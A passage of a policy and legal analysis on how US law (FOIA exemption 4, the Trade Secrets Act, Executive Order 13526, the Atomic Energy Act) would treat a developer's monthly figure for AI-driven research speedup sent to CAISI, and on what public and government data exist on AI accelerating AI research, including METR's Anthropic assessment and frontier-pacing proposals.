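No agency has the stated job of measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, but a developer could still volunteer the information. Suppose that from January 2027 a developer emails CAISI a monthly figure for this speedup. The first figure is 3.1, meaning that the developer's researchers finish in one month what would take them 3.1 months without AI. The company already calculates the figure for its own managers, has no government contract to produce it, and asks CAISI to keep it private.

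The email is unclassified when it arrives because no official has decided to classify it. Other laws protect it in the meantime, and they are important because the figure may never meet the tests for classification.

### What protects the figure on arrival

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, so a journalist could ask CAISI for the email the next day. CAISI would probably refuse under the Act's fourth exemption, which covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential.

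The figure is unlikely to be a trade secret in this sense. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., limits the term to a secret plan, formula, process or device used in production. In one case, the court held that the features and performance of airbags were not trade secrets because they concerned the finished product, not how manufacturers made it. A research-speed figure is not a plan or a process, though a description of the methods behind it might be.

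CAISI would therefore have to show that the figure is commercial, came from outside the government, and is confidential. Research speed affects the company's costs and how soon it can sell its next model, so the figure is probably commercial. But CAISI could not rely only on the harm disclosure would do to the company's business, because the same appeals court ruled in 2023 that the information itself must have a commercial nature or function.

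A company counts as a "person" under the exemption, so a figure it calculates and submits qualifies, but information the government generates does not. In 1969 a court held that the exemption did not cover the results of Veterans Administration tests on hearing aids, because government staff had done the testing, even though manufacturers had supplied the hearing aids. If CAISI ran its own experiment timing the developer's researchers with and without AI, the exemption probably would not cover those results either.

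The exemption would still apply if the company sent CAISI the hours its researchers had worked and CAISI calculated the ratio itself. In 2000, a court applied the exemption to a ratio that an agency had calculated from employers' figures.

### What counts as confidential

The Supreme Court made it easier to show that information is confidential in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much food-stamp money each store took in. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts.

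Under a 1974 test, an agency in this position usually had to show that disclosure would cause the companies substantial competitive harm. The trial judge found the evidence of harm speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). The Court held that information is confidential if its owner actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

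The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* tells agencies to consider it anyway and says it can be express or implied. An agency's long habit of protecting similar information may be enough to imply one. The developer would be safer with a written promise from CAISI, especially because CAISI has no long record of receiving figures like this one. If CAISI announced beforehand that it would publish such figures, the exemption would not apply.

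The ruling probably makes little difference to a figure that a company volunteers, because the appeals court in Washington had protected such information since 1992 if the company did not customarily publish it. The ruling would matter much more if Congress made monthly reports compulsory, because CAISI could then withhold them without proving competitive harm, which the old test required.

The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that wider protection might make some companies more willing to share information. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, worried about the effect on public scrutiny and wrote that FOIA "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". His concern applies quite directly to this example, in which the developer and CAISI both want secrecy and can arrange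 it by private email.

The protection has limits, however. If the company's chief executive mentions January's figure of 3.1 in an interview, CAISI can hardly keep calling it confidential. The company might still protect February's figure, unless it has started publishing the figures regularly.

To withhold information under FOIA, an agency must also foresee some harm from disclosing it. Courts disagree about what counts as harm when the information comes from a company. A federal appeals court in New York requires harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, while a trial court in California has held that the loss of privacy is enough. This difference could decide a request made in 2030 for the January 2027 figure, which might be useless to a competitor by then.

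### Laws that forbid or limit disclosure

A FOIA exemption allows an agency to withhold a record but does not usually forbid the agency to release it. The Trade Secrets Act, however, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose certain company information without legal authority. Officials who do so face up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Despite its name, the act also covers a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". The monthly figure describes the company's operations, so the act probably covers it.

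The Act's weakness is that another law can authorize disclosure. It may also now cover less than the FOIA exemption does. Before 2019, the appeals court in Washington held that the Act covered everything within the exemption, but the Supreme Court then broadened the exemption without changing the Act. CAISI may therefore be legally free to publish some company information that it could also withhold from a journalist.

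A cooperative research and development agreement would give the figure firmer protection. This is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party such as a company do research together. The law on these agreements bars the laboratory from disclosing the company's confidential commercial information. The laboratory can also withhold results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. CAISI could use this five-year rule to protect its own timing experiment, which the FOIA exemption probably would not cover.

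These rules apply only to information from work under the agreement. It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements with developers take this form. NIST called the 2024 agreements memorandums of understanding, but the name alone does not show what kind of contract they are.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers broader protection than either of these laws. It exempts information from FOIA, limits the purposes for which officials can use it, and prevents anyone from using it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. But the company has to submit the information to the Department of Homeland Security with a written request for protection, and CAISI is in the Commerce Department. The information must also concern the security of critical infrastructure or of the systems that protect it. Evidence that a model can shut down a power grid would fit that requirement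 well, but a figure for research speed would not.

The confidentiality terms in Executive Order 14409 apply to access to covered frontier models, so they would not automatically cover a research figure sent to CAISI. Trump also could not create a FOIA exemption by executive order, because only Congress can. At most, a promise made under the order could serve as the assurance of privacy that the Supreme Court described in 2019.

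Neither the Trade Secrets Act nor the FOIA exemption clearly stops CAISI from passing the figure to another agency. In 2025, Trump ordered agencies to remove guidance that makes it harder for them to share unclassified data with each other, according to ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*. A developer that wanted only CAISI to see its figure would need a written promise from CAISI, and other agencies might still press CAISI to share it.

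### Can an official classify it?

The main rules, still in use, are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) links to them as the governing rules and urges Congress to write stricter ones into law.

An official can classify information for the first time only if four conditions hold:

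1. The official has original classification authority, which means written permission from the president or an agency head to make such decisions.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it for the government, or controls it.
3. The information concerns one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official concludes that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

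Most CAISI staff presumably lack the authority to classify. If one of them wrote an analysis of the figure and thought it needed classifying, that person would have to protect it and send it to an agency with the right authority and expertise. The agency would have 30 days to decide.

To meet the second condition, the government would have to rely on control, which the order does not define, because the developer owns the figure and produced it for its own managers. CAISI can lock away or delete its copy of the email, so it controls that copy in the ordinary sense, which is probably enough. The government would have a much weaker claim if a CAISI evaluator had only been shown the number on a screen in the company's office and had written nothing down.

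The list of subjects is unlikely to be an obstacle. It includes "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and the capabilities of systems and projects. An official who thought AI research mattered to national security could easily fit the figure under one of these.

Describing the damage would take more thought. The order defines it as harm to national defense or foreign relations, so the developer's lost profits do not count by themselves. An official might argue that Chinese officials would try harder to steal the company's newest model if they learned about the 3.1 figure. This argument is plausible, but it would be less persuasive if the company's executives already spoke publicly about large gains in research speed. It would be more persuasive for a report that also explained which methods had produced the gains.

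A comparison between companies may be easier to classify than any one company's figure. Officials can classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not, and if this additional information meets the usual tests for classification. For example, if five developers sent CAISI monthly figures for a year, a table of all 60 would show which company was ahead, how fast its lead was growing, and perhaps when it had started using a new model, none of which a single figure would show.

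### Reasons that officials may not use

Under rules set by the Obama administration, officials also may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that does not need protection for national security.

Several of these bans could apply to the monthly figure. If the figure fell from 3.1 to 1.4 after the company told investors that AI was transforming its research, an official could not classify it to spare the company embarrassment. An official also could not classify it to stop smaller AI companies from learning how the leader worked. If CAISI had ignored a sudden jump from 3 to 9, the agency could not use classification to hide its mistake.

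These rules are hard to enforce because they depend on the official's purpose. An official who wants to avoid embarrassment can usually also describe a possible benefit to a foreign government, and may sincerely believe it. Officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently break classification rules can face sanctions, including suspension without pay or dismissal, but someone first has to show that the recorded reason was not the real one.

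Another rule forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. It would help, for example, a university scientist with a government grant to study why language models learn some kinds of reasoning faster than others. It would probably not apply to the monthly figure, because that measures how one company works. Even for basic research, an official could argue that the connection to national security was clear.

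Officials are also supposed to leave information unclassified if there is "significant doubt" about the need to classify it, and to choose the lower of two levels if they are unsure which applies. Many officials might have such doubts about a single number. But the order expressly denies anyone a right to go to court over this rule, so the rule is mainly advice to the official making the decision.

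An official who classifies the figure must set a date or event that will end the secrecy. The event could be the public release of the model the researchers were using. If the official can't settle on an earlier date, the secrecy normally lasts ten years, and it can last up to 25. Ten years seems far too long for a monthly measure of AI research, since the January 2027 figure would probably be of only historical interest by 2037.

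The email would be harder to classify after the journalist had asked for it. The agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official would have to take part in the decision or direct it, and the agency would have to consider each document separately.

### When the NSA quotes the figure

Suppose that in March 2027 the NSA writes a Secret assessment of how attractive the developer is to foreign spies, and quotes the 3.1. The number does not become classified just because a Secret document quotes it. The NSA has to mark which portions of the assessment are classified, so it could leave the sentence with the figure unclassified and mark the next sentence, about a foreign government's plans, as Secret.

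The NSA might instead decide that the figure itself meets the tests for classification. Once CAISI learned of the decision, it would have to protect its own copy too. The NSA could also list research-speed figures in a classification guide, a set of instructions on what to classify and at what level. Staff without original classification authority could then mark each new monthly figure Secret by following the guide.

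Officials call this second kind of decision derivative classification. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites government figures for 2017 of 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or about 840 for each original decision. There are no later government-wide counts because the data agencies supplied were too poor to continue them. One NSA decision to put AI research speed in a guide could therefore affect far more documents than a ruling on the January email.

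Agencies can also disagree about whether the same information should be classified. The Knight article notes that the State Department sometimes approves a document for declassification but the CIA insists that it stay secret. CAISI and the NSA could easily have the same dispute, since CAISI employees might consider a figure an ordinary business statistic while NSA analysts think it could help foreign spies. A CAISI employee with authorized access to the information could formally challenge its classification and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies.

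Two more FOIA exemptions become relevant at this stage. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, if that law either requires the agency to withhold it or sets out what the agency should withhold. One such law, the National Security Agency Act of 1959, allows the NSA to withhold information about its activities even if the information is unclassified.

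The table shows how copies of the same figure could end up with different protections.

| Copy | Likely status | Main grounds for refusing a FOIA request |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own record | Commercially confidential | None needed, because it is not a federal record |
| The email at CAISI | Unclassified, with controls on access | Exemption 4 |
| CAISI's table of five developers | Unclassified, unless an official classifies the collection | Exemption 4, and exemption 1 if classified |
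| The NSA's Secret assessment | Classified in some or all portions | Exemptions 1 and 3, and exemption 4 for the figure |

The journalist might therefore get nothing from the NSA even if a judge ordered CAISI to release the email. Exemption 4 would not usually cover the NSA's own conclusions, such as a judgment that the company is two months from a breakthrough, because government analysts produced them. It might cover them if a reader could work out the company's figure from them.

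### May the developer publish its own copy?

In most cases, a developer may publish its own data even after the government classifies its copy. Executive Order 13526 governs information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. The developer calculated the 3.1 figure before CAISI received it and keeps its own record after sending the government a copy, so it could publish the figure on its website even after the NSA had classified the government's copy.

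A contract could change this. If the government had paid the developer to calculate the figure, officials could classify it from the start, because the developer would have produced it for the government. The company might also have promised CAISI not to publish the figures. Cleared employees who read the NSA's assessment could not repeat its findings, so the company would be wise to keep its own calculations separate.

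Without such a contract, the government would need another legal basis to stop publication. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, found no standing authority for an agency to classify sensitive AI research. They argued that Congress would have to grant this power explicitly, because the Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorize policies of such importance.

Such a law might still violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans imposed before publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government asked the courts to stop the New York Times from publishing a classified Defense Department study. The government lost, and the study's classification did not by itself prevent publication.

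Justice Potter Stewart wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat this as the standard that a ban on publishing AI research would have to meet. A company's research might get somewhat less protection than a university's, because courts sometimes give the government more room to restrict commercial speech. Even so, publishing one number for research speed seems unlikely to cause such damage. The government would have a much stronger case for blocking the publication of working instructions for an attack on hospitals.

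### Where secrecy reaches private information

Nuclear information is the main exception to the rule that information is classified only once someone in government classifies it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data include all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified them. Restricted Data are classified from the moment someone creates them, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government document.

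*AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, describes two cases in which the government restricted private citizens' work on nuclear weapons. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it put certain concepts together for the first time. A federal judge temporarily blocked its publication.

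The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional, and the judge's decision does not bind other courts.

Zhang and Henderson argue that an AI model's instructions for a nuclear bomb could violate the same law, even if the model pieced them together from public sources. They suggest that the weights themselves might be Restricted Data if users could extract nuclear secrets from them. The risk would be greater for open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model can at least filter its answers. But Zhang and Henderson probably overstate the risk when they write that there is a "high chance" of liability, because the criminal provisions require an intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the information will be used to do so, and the main precedent is one preliminary ruling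 about a magazine.

The monthly figure is not Restricted Data, because it concerns AI research, not nuclear weapons. A measure of how much AI had sped up the design of a new warhead might be Restricted Data. Congress could pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act for AI research, and Mark and Scher regard the Act as a useful precedent. They also point out that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, whereas a court might find the danger from AI research too speculative to justify a ban.

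The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government order a private owner to keep quiet, but only about an invention. When someone applies for a patent, a defense agency can review the application. If the agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. An inventor who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years, and one who obeys can ask for compensation.

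This law might apply if a developer tried to patent a method for AI agents to design and run experiments without human help. The developer can avoid most of the risk by keeping the method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent, as AI companies often do. The law does not apply to the 3.1 figure because it is a measurement, not an invention.

A developer may be less free to publish in practice than in law, as the government's pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 suggests. A company that depends on officials for contracts or export licenses might agree not to publish its research speed if the NSA asked, even though the NSA could not easily stop it from publishing.

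If the company published the figure anyway, the government's copy would not automatically become unclassified. A CAISI employee who read the 3.1 in a newspaper would still have no right to confirm it.

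## Does the government hold data on how fast AI is speeding up AI research?

No public document shows a US agency collecting figures like the monthly 3.1 in the example above. Outsiders have had their closest look at such data in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

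The public record of CAISI's and the NSA's work is about what models can do, especially in cyberattacks, and contains little about how companies use the models in their own research. Either agency may have learned more in private.

### What the data would contain

AI companies increasingly hand parts of their research to their own AI systems. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on November 30, 2026, calls this AI R&D automation. AI agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. If people were no longer involved at all, each generation of AI would build the next, which is called recursive self-improvement.

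The simplest measure of automation is the share of research work that AI does. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). A company can count this easily, but the figure is easy to misread because a person may have specified and checked every line. It would be more useful to know who chose the experiments. An OpenAI employee has said that the company largely automated the training of experimental models but that people still direct the work (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*).

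A company can also measure how much faster its staff work with AI. It could survey them, but people are poor judges of this. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such effects. Timing similar tasks with and without AI would be more reliable, but half of the researchers would have to work without their best tools for a while.

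A third measure is based on compute, the computing power that AI systems run on. A company might record that AI agents directed 30 percent of its research compute in January and 45 percent in February. This measure matters more as agents take over experiments, because the number of researchers then becomes a weaker indicator of how much research is being done.

The last two measures are the abilities of unreleased models and the time between a model's first use inside the company and its release. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Anyone testing only public models in early December was therefore testing weaker models than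 Anthropic already had.

Unreleased models can also change the apparent pace of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times and made the single-jump explanation hard to defend.

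### Why faster coding is not equally fast progress

Suppose an experiment at an AI company takes ten working days. Researchers spend four days writing code, four waiting for the experiment to run, and two deciding what to test and interpreting the result. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the coding takes 0.8 days and the whole experiment takes 6.8. The experiment is then only about 1.5 times as fast as before.

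In general, if coding takes up a share p of the time and AI makes it s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole experiment is

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is 0.4 and s is 5. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the experiment would still take six days, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. A company could therefore truthfully report that its coders work five times as fast, but an official would be badly wrong to take this to mean five times as much progress.

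The calculation is less exact for real researchers because they would adapt. They could gain more than the formula suggests by preparing a second experiment while the first was running. They could also waste some of the gain. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one participant pointed out that when code is easier to produce, a team can try more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Others at METR disagree with how Kwa modeled this.

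More experiments do not guarantee better models either. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the process into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, that labor adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. The second stage may weaken if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the view that such a shortage would already have kept speed from doubling, but considers a later shortage plausible.

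The hypothetical 3.1 measures only what researchers get done, so it would not show how fast the company's models were improving. To work that out, an agency would also need to know how the researchers spent their time before AI, how much compute they had, and how the models' scores changed.

Errors in these figures grow when people use them to make forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favors a measure called coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It subtracts one from the uplift, estimates how long the result takes to double, and projects it forward to the level expected of a fully automated coder. If a company reported an uplift of 1.5 but the true figure was 1.25, the forecast would start from 0.5 instead of 0.25 and be off by one doubling period.

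### What CAISI and the NSA are known to collect

CAISI tested some of the relevant abilities, in software and AI development, jointly with Britain in late 2024. It has not published a similar test of an unreleased American model since. The October 2024 memorandum that asked for tests of automated model development is no longer in force.

The May 2026 agreements could allow for more, because they provide for joint research, which might include research automation. However, NIST described the agreements in terms of national-security capabilities and risks, and its announcement does not mention any requirement for companies to share internal research measures.

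Executive Order 14409 covers models based only on their cyber abilities. A model that is very good at AI research will often be good at hacking too, since both involve a lot of programming, so the NSA will probably get access to many of the relevant models anyway. The agency wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing program. NSA staff with access to a model could test how well it designs experiments, but that would not tell them how many experiments the company had let it design.

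There is no sign so far of a CAISI evaluation, agreement or request for information devoted to automated AI research. CAISI's draft guide to measuring uplift comes closest, because the same kind of trial could compare AI researchers working with and without a model. The primer from Britain's institute describes what evidence would help governments track automation, and CAISI does not seem to have published an equivalent. These gaps are only moderate evidence that CAISI isn't working on the subject, because the press could miss a mention of such work in a job notice or a small contract.

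Officials might also hear about acceleration informally. CAISI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If a company executive mentioned a figure on a call and nobody wrote it down, there would be no record for a journalist to request or another agency to check.

The table sets the five measures against what is public and what agencies are known to have.

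| Measure | What is public | Known federal collection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research work done by AI | Anthropic's figure for merged code | None |
| Speed-up of staff | Summaries of Anthropic's surveys, and METR's criticism of one | None |
| Compute spent on automated research | Very little | None |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Charts from Anthropic and OpenAI | CAISI tests some models before release |
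| Time between internal use and release | Dates of some unreleased models | Perhaps some, through tests before release |

Reviving Biden's reporting rule might not fill the gaps. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, often far less, according to 机器之心. These included models that advanced the frontier. A company that uses AI to find more efficient training methods could greatly speed up its research while its models stay below a compute threshold.

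### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic already collects much of what an agency would want. Its February 2026 risk report drew on tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For the later investigation, Anthropic gave METR the scores of internal models, data on each stage of training, analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

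METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

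The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's overall judgment was about 2, and it said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

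METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less sure about the 80 percent.

Benchmark scores alone can't show what caused a speed-up. The best score on a similar public index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, and few people would attribute the change to AI doing AI research. To separate AI's contribution from that of a new training method, METR needed evidence from inside the company.

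Much of that evidence is missing from the published version. METR could not describe important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since describing what speeds up research could also help a competitor. But the public has to trust METR on many points, and METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies if it criticized redactions.

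The redactions also affect how people understand Anthropic's own statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator.

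The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but readers of the public version could not see how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. A government official with only the public version would have had little reason to ask whether it had.

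Salvaggio is skeptical of the whole exercise. He says METR has close ties to the industry and notes that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position benefits if investors believe its AI is building better AI. The objection has some merit, and METR's refusal of payment only partly addresses it. But a company trying to impress investors would probably not have published the more cautious version of its estimate in August.

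The AI Futures Project gave the findings more weight. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. One company's internal data can therefore change forecasts for the whole field. There is no comparable outside study of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### What outsiders can measure for themselves

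METR tests public models on tasks that it has timed skilled people doing. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that the model completes 50% of the time. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than the originals. They found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

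The models were weaker at tasks that called for judgment than at coding. Newsroom America reported that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the ten-day experiment above, they could take over most of the four days of coding but would be less help in the two days of deciding what to test.

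AI companies have recently started publishing a more sensitive measure. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text once it has finished pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Companies usually plot the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. On that code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

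If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A model with a perplexity of 2.1 is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely fragments. Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and to cross each limit only once they could monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him accepting that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

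Anthropic replied with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and reward. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The two companies' curves also can't be compared directly, because each company tests on its own code.

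Open-weight models seem to improve in ways that loss does not measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that models with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If this also held for closed models, which is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most.

The greatest weakness of loss curves as a measure of acceleration is that they don't show whether people or AI did the research. Loss would fall just as fast if a hundred excellent new researchers at Anthropic made the discoveries as if Claude did. But the curves are still among the few public signs of what these companies have in development, because they include unreleased models.

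### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures within a day. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

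The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that automated research would speed up progress while competition kept any one company from slowing down. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it believed progress might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it.

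The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. But a government that took up the request would need data on how fast AI is speeding up AI research, both to decide when to slow down and to check that everyone had done so. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* stresses the need for checks, since companies and countries would want to verify that their rivals were keeping to an agreement. Tests of released models would not be enough, because a company could appear to comply by delaying a release while still using the model to build its successor.

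The government would also need to choose a method of measurement in advance. If five companies agreed to slow down once any of them was improving its models at twice its 2025 pace, each would have a strong incentive to choose the method that gave it the lowest number. METR's benchmark analysis of Anthropic produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on reasonable choices of method, so Anthropic could have been well below the limit or far above it.

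### Proposals for reporting

Researchers were asking for better evidence before the letter. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop in July 2025 on how far AI research could be automated. CSET's January 2026 report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, set out where the experts disagreed and what new evidence could help resolve those disagreements.

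Later proposals differ mainly in who would get the data. Under Pachocki's plan, each company would measure itself, with no outside checker. Kaplan's reply includes evaluators who would work inside the companies, as METR did at Anthropic. The journalist Kelsey Piper wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena could get Congress the unredacted report without a new law, but the report would cover only one company at one point in time, and its data would need updating within months.

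The six companies in the September accord agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors could look at internal use of AI, but under the accord they report their findings to company boards.

A federal duty to report seems unlikely under the present administration. When the White House presented the accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The SAFE AI Act, which would let CAISI enforce limits on capability growth, is still a draft.

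California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default and are exempt from the state's public records law.

This duty covers only risk, so a developer that had doubled its pace of research but saw no resulting danger of catastrophe would not have to report the increase. The Act also defines a frontier model by the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations. Although the Act counts later training as well as the original run, some of the efficient models that McCandlish described might still fall outside it. Even so, a state emergency office may be getting more regular information than CAISI is about how AI companies use their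 unreleased models.

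## Would classification keep acceleration data safer?

If CAISI began collecting figures like the monthly 3.1, it would hold a second copy of data that had existed only inside a company. Classification could make CAISI's copy harder to steal, but it can't make the data safer than if the company had never shared them, because the company keeps the original on its own network, which is usually less secure than a classified one.

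Suppose, for illustration, that each year spies have a 10 percent chance of stealing the data from the company and a separate 5 percent chance of stealing it from an ordinary government network. The chance that they steal it from at least one of the two in a given year is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5 percent. If a classified network cuts the chance of theft from the government to 1 percent, the total falls to 10.9 percent. Classification would then remove most of the risk that sharing added, but nearly all of the remaining risk would be at the company.

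Sharing the data would make it safer overall only if it led the government to help protect the company's original copy. If advice from the NSA cut the company's own risk from 10 to 6 percent, the total risk would be about 7 percent. But the NSA could give that advice without seeing any research figures.

Supporters of classification can still argue that foreign intelligence services want the data, that classified systems are harder to breach, that the threat of prison deters leaks, and that companies share more when publication is unlikely. The evidence is strongest that classified systems are harder to breach.

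### Do foreign governments want the data?

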